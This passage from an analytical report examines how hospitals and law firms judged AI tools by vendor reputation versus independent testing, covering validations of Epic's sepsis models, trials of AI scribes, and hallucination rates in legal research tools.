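Epic also said that hospitals should validate and tune a model before deploying it. This is good advice, and it implies that a buyer shouldn't rely on the developer's figures alone. Epic told Jercich that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but that doesn't help outside researchers or hospitals still choosing between developers.

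### Other hospitals, other results

Version 1's performance varied widely between hospitals. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In very sick patients, other problems can look like sepsis. The researchers thought the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

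The model performed especially poorly in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. Their operator, Harris Health, switched on version 1 in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan study appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined all 145,885 adult encounters from the following year, using the live alert threshold of 6, as Epic recommended. The alert preceded sepsis by six hours or less in only 14.7% of cases, and sepsis followed only 7.6% of alerts within that time. Counting alerts at any time in the hospital stay raised the share of sepsis cases with an alert to about 42%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

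Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a 2023 study in which Epic's model was more accurate than the alternatives at higher thresholds. But it missed more sepsis cases and gave later warnings than two standard bedside scores, which are simple and non-proprietary.

There was also evidence in Epic's favour from a randomised trial, which is much better evidence of benefit than any AUROC. In 2021 researchers at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported a trial in an emergency department where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. Patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

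The trial doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because the hospitals, patients and responses to the alerts were different. Two MetroHealth researchers later found an AUROC of 0.77 for version 1 in a safety-net emergency department, within the range Epic had claimed. Sending the alerts to pharmacists during the trial may have helped staff act on them quickly. Kamran and colleagues cite another hospital study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

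Cull's study also reported a large benefit, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias. The study compared patients before and after the change, and a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients would then fall even if treatment had not improved.

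### Learning from the doctors

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 9:20 the model processes the new orders and raises the patient's score above the alert threshold. At 11:00 the last laboratory result arrives, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional test would count the alert as a warning 100 minutes before sepsis, although the doctor had acted before the alert appeared.

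Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so it could gain credit in this way. Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
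|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In about 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition, so the problem affected most of the patients the alert was meant to help. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist and co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that she suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

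Much of the fall to 0.47 probably happened because prediction is harder for any model early in a hospital stay, when there is less data about each patient. To check for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied at least partly on the orders.

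### A different model under a similar name

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Michigan results appeared four months later, so they can't have prompted the work, though they may have influenced it. Epic told the magazine that it released the new version in August, but Dutta and colleagues date the release to November 2022.

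The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. This method can learn that a combination of signs is dangerous even when each is harmless alone. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. This is plausible, since the definition dates from 2016 and version 1 was trained on earlier data.

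The more important change for buyers is that each hospital can fit version 2 to its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Epic specified the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The group then matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. Two hospitals' copies of version 2 may therefore score the same patient differently.

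Hospitals again adopted the model well before there was independent evidence from several health systems. In May 2025, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 78 healthcare organisations used version 2 and 125 used version 1. By August, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used version 2, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organisations still used version 1. No team had yet reported an external validation of version 2 at more than one health system.

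### The February 2026 results

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth. The team included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had co-written the critical 2021 study. They analysed 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, from the period just after each health system adopted version 2. All four had fitted the model to their own patients beforehand.

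Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. Wong and colleagues attribute these figures to a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company. The outside results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Michigan was just below Epic's range, OHSU was within it, and the other two were above it.

Version 1 was still running silently at all four systems, which allowed a direct comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better on every measure at every site. This comparison is fairer than one with the 0.63 from 2021, because both versions scored the same patients and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis. At some sites, version 1 did reach Epic's original range.

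Version 2 seems to depend much less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The model's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy at Mass General Brigham when they discarded scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

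The good AUROCs conceal large differences between the four systems:

| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value at that threshold | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| OHSU | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its positive predictive value was lower than OHSU's because its patients had sepsis much less often. After exclusions, 18 in every 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth involved sepsis, compared with 64 at OHSU.

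The exclusions follow Epic's advice. Scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no result from a complete blood count, a standard laboratory test. Wong and colleagues therefore ignored those scores and left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a result. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. At the threshold of 14, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added nothing, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that "60% sensitivity" means the model will catch 60% of its sepsis patients.

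The mix of patients can also raise an AUROC. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of the 198,494 encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to tell apart from the very sick. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, and the median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was only about five hours, so patient mix may partly explain those two systems' high scores.

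Version 2's results in the four-system study may also be inflated because staff could see its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the cases it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which suggests this effect was small. At Mass General Brigham, staff couldn't see the scores, and the AUROC was similar. Neither study measured whether version 2 saved lives.

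### Why a hospital cannot copy another's threshold

A score of 30 is only a position on a scale, not a 30% chance of sepsis, and the same score may mean different things in different hospitals' fitted models.

Suppose ten patients at Hospital A develop sepsis. Their highest scores beforehand are 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 20, 26, 31, 40 and 55. A threshold of 14 catches six of them, a sensitivity of 60%. At Hospital B, the ten scores are 11, 19, 27, 33, 37, 41, 48, 56, 62 and 75, and a threshold of 37 catches six. If Hospital A copies Hospital B's threshold, it catches only two of its ten. If Hospital B copies Hospital A's, it catches nine, but it also flags every patient without sepsis who scores between 14 and 36, and staff may start to ignore the alerts.

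The thresholds of 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory are real, but the patients are invented. Even if Emory had published its threshold with an excellent AUROC, Michigan would still have needed its own data to discover that 37 was far too high to achieve the same sensitivity there.

Even a single hospital group may need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms across all patients, but the best score for those admitted through the emergency department was 18. At 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and 11% of its flags were correct. At 18, it caught 69% of cases among emergency admissions and 20% of its flags were correct, but it would still have flagged more than a third of those admissions.

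Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used that threshold to test version 2 at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, without fitting the model to local patients. It caught 62% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 14.5%. A threshold of 25 seems a reasonable place for a hospital to begin testing, but the results from Michigan and Emory show how far above or below it the right value can be.

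The best threshold also depends on how many patients the staff can see, even when the accuracy of the predictions stays the same. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, in which those flagged have a 60% chance of asking for a service and the rest have a 10% chance. Flagging the 40 people at highest risk leads to 24 requests from them and 6 from the rest. If the service has room for 40 people, ten places go unused, and it is better to flag 60. If it has room for only 10 and assigns places to applicants at random, people with little need crowd out those with more, and it is better to flag 30.

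The same reasoning applies when a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to check on a patient. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation with data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 could also outperform one with 0.826 by as much as 22.8% when each used its own best threshold. Although simulated, these results are a good reason not to choose between two sepsis models based on a small difference in AUROC.

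### Counting patients or counting alerts

For most of these figures, researchers treat each hospital stay as a single prediction. They usually take the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. But nurses receive alerts throughout the day, and an alert on Monday is of little use if the patient develops sepsis on Friday.

Wong and colleagues therefore also examined every individual score. At the same thresholds, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

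The choice of method mattered even more at Tufts. Tuttle and colleagues found that version 2's AUROC was 0.86 when they judged it by patient and 0.62 when they judged it by prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after the first, a common way to reduce the burden, the AUROC fell to 0.53, perhaps because early false alerts muted later ones that would have been correct.

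Tufts had not fitted the model to its patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expected that doing so would improve it. When each prediction was scored separately, the fitted models in the four-system study had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. The studies' methods differ too much to show how much of the gap between these results and Tufts's is due to fitting. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch can reasonably use the per-patient figure, but one that plans to interrupt nurses with alerts also needs to know how many of those alerts will be useful.

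### What Epic's name could not tell buyers

Before outside tests, the evidence for the two versions looked much the same to a buyer. Both came from a well-known company, ran inside the hospital's own record system and had good AUROCs from Epic's internal testing. Version 1's figures did not hold up at Michigan, while version 2's held up at four health systems and again at Mass General Brigham. Epic was also accurate about version 2's main weakness, its low positive predictive value. It reported values of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, and the outside results ranged from 13% to 26%.

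A hospital that trusted Epic's reputation would have accepted both versions, while one that concluded from the Michigan study that Epic couldn't build a sepsis model would have rejected both and missed a substantial improvement. The second mistake is easy to make because papers still cite the old results. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the four-system study, used the 0.63 from Michigan as an example of AI falling short of expectations, in a passage that doesn't mention which version it concerned.

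A careful buyer in 2022 had some reason to expect version 2 to be better. Epic had adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and allowed hospitals to fit the model to their own patients, which addressed known faults in version 1. But this was information about the product rather than Epic's reputation, and a buyer had to understand the earlier criticism to see why the changes mattered.

Epic's customers were slow to respond to the bad news about version 1, as Rasmusen's model of umbrella branding would predict for an add-on to a product that is hard to replace. Harris Health switched on version 1 after the Michigan results, and more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025, even though Epic offered a replacement. Some may have had good local results or lacked the staff to fit a new model, and others may never have checked how well version 1 performed locally.

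Epic now cites the four-system study in its own defence. A spokesperson told TechTarget that it was an independent validation of the current model, and that the model's built-in fitting addresses differences between sites. Both points are fair, but the four systems had all fitted the model before the study, and their thresholds and false alarm rates still differed widely. Wong and colleagues concluded that each hospital should validate version 2 on its own patients.

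## AI note-taking in US hospitals

Writing notes is now the most common use of AI in US hospitals. An AI scribe listens while a doctor talks to a patient, then drafts the record of the visit. Most hospitals that use one adopted it before a medical journal published what UCLA Health describes as the first randomised trial of the technology. Trials have since found benefits, though the time savings are small. In the one trial that compared two products, Microsoft's did no better than a lesser-known rival's.

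### From recording to note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how an AI scribe works at Stanford Health Care in California. The doctor records the conversation with Epic's phone app. Microsoft's DAX Copilot turns the recording into draft text, which appears within minutes in four sections of the patient's record: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor corrects the draft, then confirms that they have reviewed it and that they told the patient about the recording.

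The software can make errors when it transcribes speech or when it condenses the transcript into a note. But a scribe is easier to judge than a sepsis alert, because the doctor sees every draft and has just heard the conversation. In the economists' terms, it is closer to an experience good. Reading each line carefully uses up some of the time the scribe saved, though, and a missing symptom is harder to notice than a wrong one.

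### How fast hospitals adopted it

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology every year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes new text, in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the next survey, which ran from April to October 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 73% used AI scribes.

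The rise from 32% to 77% overstates the growth, because the 2024 figure covers only AI built into the electronic health record and the 2025 figure covers all generative AI. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still almost double the 2024 level and slightly more than the 56% expected if every hospital that planned to adopt it in the coming year had done so.

These figures count hospitals, and a hospital with a ten-doctor pilot counts as much as one that gives every doctor a scribe. They don't show how many visits a scribe records.

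Hospitals have bought generative AI from a wider range of companies than they have bought predictive AI, which includes sepsis alerts. The table shows what share of the hospitals using each kind in 2025 had tools from each source. Many hospitals had tools from more than one source.

| | EHR developer | Third party | Self-developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative AI | 61% | 85% | 29% |

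Richwine and colleagues think most of the hospitals with "self-developed" models had adapted commercial ones, for instance by writing their own instructions, rather than building models from scratch. According to *Large Language Models in Surgery*, Epic and its competitor Oracle have built their own scribes, but scribes from outside companies such as Abridge and Microsoft connect to the main record systems. A third-party scribe can therefore be almost as convenient as one from the EHR developer.

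### Why Epic's customers adopt more

In 2025, hospitals with Epic's record system were 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than otherwise similar hospitals, and 21 points more likely to use predictive AI. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of about 21 points between customers of leading EHR developers and other hospitals in the two previous surveys. Trust in Epic could explain the higher adoption among its customers, but so could easy integration or the customers' wealth.

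The survey data are most useful for testing the wealth explanation. Richwine and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much adoption differs between Epic's customers and other hospitals after allowing for size, ownership, location, membership of a hospital group and several financial measures. Hospitals with operating margins in the top fifth were 11 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, but the Epic gap of 20 percentage points remains after allowing for this, so profitability doesn't seem to explain it. However, one year's margin is a crude measure of wealth, and the regression doesn't include the size of a hospital's IT department or its enthusiasm for new technology. If hospitals that are keen on new technology tend to choose Epic, some of the gap is due to their enthusiasm rather than to Epic.

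Among hospitals that used generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely to have tools from their EHR developer but no more likely to have tools from third parties. General enthusiasm for AI can't fully explain this gap, because it should have raised both figures. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from Epic's own products. Customers might choose these because they trust Epic or because the products are easy to switch on, and other EHR developers may have had less to sell. The survey didn't cover trust or price, so its data can't separate these explanations.

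Hospitals seem to prefer their EHR developer's AI for work done inside the record. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients in the online portal, 77% relied solely on their EHR developer's tools, as did 67% of those that used AI for discharge summaries. But 83% of those with a chatbot for patients, and 73% of those using AI to help read medical images, got it only from other sources. This is what one would expect if integration mattered more than the developer's name. The evidence isn't conclusive, because EHR developers may not offer good tools for the other tasks.

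*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, an Epic customer, reviewed several scribes "with a focus on EHR-integrated solutions" and chose Microsoft's for an eight-month pilot. The pilot grew from 10 users to more than 90. Their feedback was positive and an early analysis suggested that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation, so Vanderbilt gave it to all its outpatient and emergency doctors. Microsoft's reputation may have helped it win the pilot, but Vanderbilt had evidence from its own pilot before the wider rollout.

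Cost can matter too. UW Health in Wisconsin paid for remote human scribes for 250 clinicians before it introduced an AI scribe from Abridge, a specialist in the technology. Afterwards, 35 clinicians had human scribes and costs had fallen by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. A hospital with similar scribe costs has a good reason to try an AI scribe, whoever makes it.

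Some hospitals may not know whose reputation they are relying on. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a sudden jump may partly reflect how people filled in the form.

### How many hospitals test

Published figures for local testing differ even when they come from the same survey. The 82% from Chang and colleagues includes hospitals that had checked any of their predictive models for accuracy, while the 71% includes only those that had checked all or most. A hospital that runs ten models and has tested one would count toward the 82% but not the 71%. Everson and colleagues report a lower figure for "most or all", 66%, probably because they also counted hospitals whose models were not built into the record system.

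An even smaller share of hospitals, 47%, had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after introducing them. A third had done none of these for most of their models.

In the data from Chang and colleagues, only about 3% of respondents said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, but another 15% answered "don't know". The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about health technology, so those "don't know" answers aren't reassuring.

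None of these figures covers scribes, because the 2024 testing questions were about predictive models. A smaller survey of 27 health systems covered AI more broadly (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). In it, 92% said they tested AI before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or test environment for doing so, so many of the tests may be informal.

Hospitals' testing habits are related to how quickly they adopted generative AI. The next table groups hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 by how many of the three kinds of testing they applied to most or all of their models.

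| Kinds of testing | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to adopt early. This holds when hospitals that did one kind of testing are compared with those that did all three, even after adjusting for other characteristics. But hospitals that did no testing were the slowest to adopt. If reputation regularly took the place of testing, many of these hospitals would probably have bought a scribe from a trusted developer. Instead, more than half of them had no plans to use generative AI within the year, perhaps because they lacked money and staff for any new system.

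### A famous developer and a smaller one

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles that compared Microsoft's DAX with a scribe from Nabla, a much smaller company. The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to use DAX, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025. UCLA and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial, and neither developer is listed as a funder. But UCLA had a stake in the result, because it was testing the scribes in its own clinics and the lead author is its chief AI officer.

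Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the control group. For Microsoft's DAX, the reduction was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compared the products directly and found that Nabla users spent 7.8% less time than DAX users. The plausible range for that difference is 0.1% to 15.5%, so the evidence that Nabla is faster is weak. The trial does make it unlikely that DAX had a large advantage over Nabla in time saved, which a buyer relying on Microsoft's reputation might have expected.

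The savings were small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe accounts for only about 23 seconds of the drop. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes.

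One reason is that doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in only 33.5%. If all the time Nabla saved came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved an average of about 78 seconds per visit, although doctors may have picked the visits where a scribe would help most.

Both scribes seemed to reduce burnout among doctors. Burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group, even with DAX, which saved hardly any time. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe and many had volunteered for the trial, so some of the improvement could come from enthusiasm for a new tool. But a scribe might make the work less tiring without making it faster, for example by letting a doctor look at the patient instead of the screen.

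### Other evidence on time and burnout

The Wisconsin trial tested Abridge's scribe on 66 clinicians at UW Health, without funding from Abridge. Majid Afshar and his co-investigator Baumann randomly divided the clinicians into three groups of 21 to 23, which received the scribe at different times, so that those still waiting served as a comparison. Afshar compared scribes to new drugs in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, arguing that both need clinical trials to show whether they work as intended. IBM's Andrew Norden had earlier compared Watson for Oncology to a parachute, meaning that it did not need such a trial.

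Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. The AI scribe also seemed to reduce work outside normal hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the investigators removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

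Clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. This heavier use may help explain the larger saving. All the clinicians had said they were willing to use the scribe, so hospitals that give scribes to reluctant doctors will probably see a smaller saving.

A much larger study without random assignment found similar savings. It compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. Rebecca Mishuris, a co-author of the study, thought the time saved was too small to fully explain changes in burnout.

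Weaker studies have produced more striking figures. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have improved anyway.

Doctors also seem to overestimate how much time they save. In a pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most reported saving hours each week on work outside clinic time. According to the software's logs, even the heaviest users saved only 13.6 minutes a day on note writing, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Burnout did not change significantly. The comparison is rough because the two time measures cover different kinds of work and different groups of doctors. Klein and Leffler's argument relies on customers telling one another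 how well a product works. If satisfied doctors overestimate the benefit, a scribe can gain a better reputation than it deserves even when its developer is honest.

A developer's fame also affects how much evidence exists. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of scribes, dominated by Abridge and DAX. It rated the evidence on time saved as low certainty. A careful buyer may prefer a well-known scribe because researchers have tested it more, even if a less famous one is just as good.

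### Invented and missing text

In 2024, much of the concern about errors centred on Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of the transcriptions it tested contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. It classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla had built its scribe on Whisper and deleted the original recordings, which would prevent a hospital from checking a disputed note against what was said.

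The research examined raw transcripts from the 2023 version of Whisper, including some of people with a language disorder, rather than finished medical notes. The UCLA trial, which began the month after the press report, is more recent and closer to what a hospital buys. Its doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally" with both products. Their average ratings were 2.8 for Nabla and 2.7 for DAX on a five-point scale. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one case of mild harm to a patient.

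Nabla's notes don't seem to have been noticeably worse than Microsoft's, but the ratings reflect only errors that doctors spotted. *AI Scribes in Health Care* cites other evaluations that found potentially high rates of omissions and invented text, and warns that these could lead to misdiagnoses.

In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann used a language model to score 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. A set of notes with averages this high can still include a small number of dangerous ones. The investigators also warned that the developer could change the scribe without telling the hospital, so they monitored its use for sudden shifts.

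### What buyers learn late

Some disappointments concern time savings or installation more than accuracy. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say*, David Whitling, the chief medical information officer at Boulder Community Health in Colorado, said early marketing had created unrealistic expectations about how much time AI would save clinicians. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before it went live because installing it was "far more complex than what we were told", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*.

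*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, November 2026) reported that hospital technology chiefs were dropping tools that patients had ignored or that Epic had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras for detecting falls at Renown Health. A few stories from executives willing to talk to the trade press can't show how common such regrets are. But a tool that passes an accuracy test can still go unused, and a hospital may find that out only by offering it to patients.

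The risk that a smaller company's tool will become redundant could also explain some of Epic's advantage. A hospital that expects Epic to release its own version has a reason to wait for it, even if the smaller company's product is better today. The hospital would be judging Epic's market power and would not need to believe that Epic's AI is accurate.

Nebraska Medicine found a problem earlier, during a pilot. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it tried an AI tool for its cancer registry, its database of cancer cases, and ended the pilot when accuracy levelled off near 80%.

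## Legal research tools in law firms

American lawyers have long done most of their research in LexisNexis's database and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. In late 2023 both companies began selling AI tools that answer legal questions in ordinary prose. The companies' reputation gave law firms a reason to trust these tools, but that reputation came from the databases, a different product. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the tools systematically for the first time in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

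### Why firms trust the two companies

A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist, or one that a higher court has overruled, can lose a motion and face sanctions. Legal databases help prevent both mistakes because they contain real cases and flag those that are no longer good law. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, reported in *VLAIR* (2025) that many in the industry believe lawyers should do research only with established products built on such databases. It called this view "not unfounded", noting that lawyers and others had already filed more than 370 court documents containing AI errors.

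*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar count above 400 and notes that most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots. This is some evidence in favour of the research platforms, but the count probably makes them look more reliable than they are. A tool that links to real documents will seldom invent a case, and a judge is less likely to notice a real case that doesn't support the point than an invented one. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained of this problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. A lawyer can check in seconds that a case exists but has to read it to find out whether it supports the answer.

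By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun using some form of AI, and 35% of a broader sample of 384 firms worked with at least one provider of generative AI. These figures don't explain why firms chose particular vendors. Some firms may have chosen for convenience, because the two companies put their AI tools on research platforms that lawyers already use. Ryan Keech, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, told a court in 2025 that clients increasingly demand that their lawyers become familiar with such tools. A firm under that pressure might pick the best-known vendor without believing that its tool is the most accurate.

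### How the tools work

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a lawyer types a question, the software searches the company's database for relevant documents, often by looking for text that resembles the question. It then passes the question and the documents to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.

Magesh and colleagues compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to an open-book exam. Suppose a lawyer asks what year the Supreme Court decided an obscure case. A language model alone may give a plausible but wrong year. With RAG, the software looks up the case, and the model only has to copy the year.

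Either step can fail. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. That case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion and hardly anyone has cited it. The search had probably matched Wilgarten's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

Searching for passages that resemble the question is especially risky in law, because a passage can match closely but come from the wrong state or an overruled case. Judgments also describe arguments that the court rejected, and the model has to distinguish these from the ruling.

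### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* found no clear evidence for any of these claims.

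LexisNexis's claim that its linked citations were hallucination-free could be true in a narrow sense, if every link led to a real document. By that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, whether or not it was relevant, would also be hallucination-free. When LexisNexis released a second version in 2024, it was more careful, writing that "our promise is not perfection", but it still said that linked citations were hallucination-free.

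### The Stanford study

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts in different regions disagreed. Another 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions in March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look worst.

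The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer with any false statement counted as a hallucination, and so did a true answer whose cited source didn't support it. A refusal, or a true answer without a citation for its key claims, counted as incomplete. For example, a tool might correctly say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. That answer would count as accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and as incomplete if it cited nothing. A fourth reviewer who hadn't seen the original grades re-marked 48 answers and gave 85% of them the same grade.

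The last column of this table follows from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
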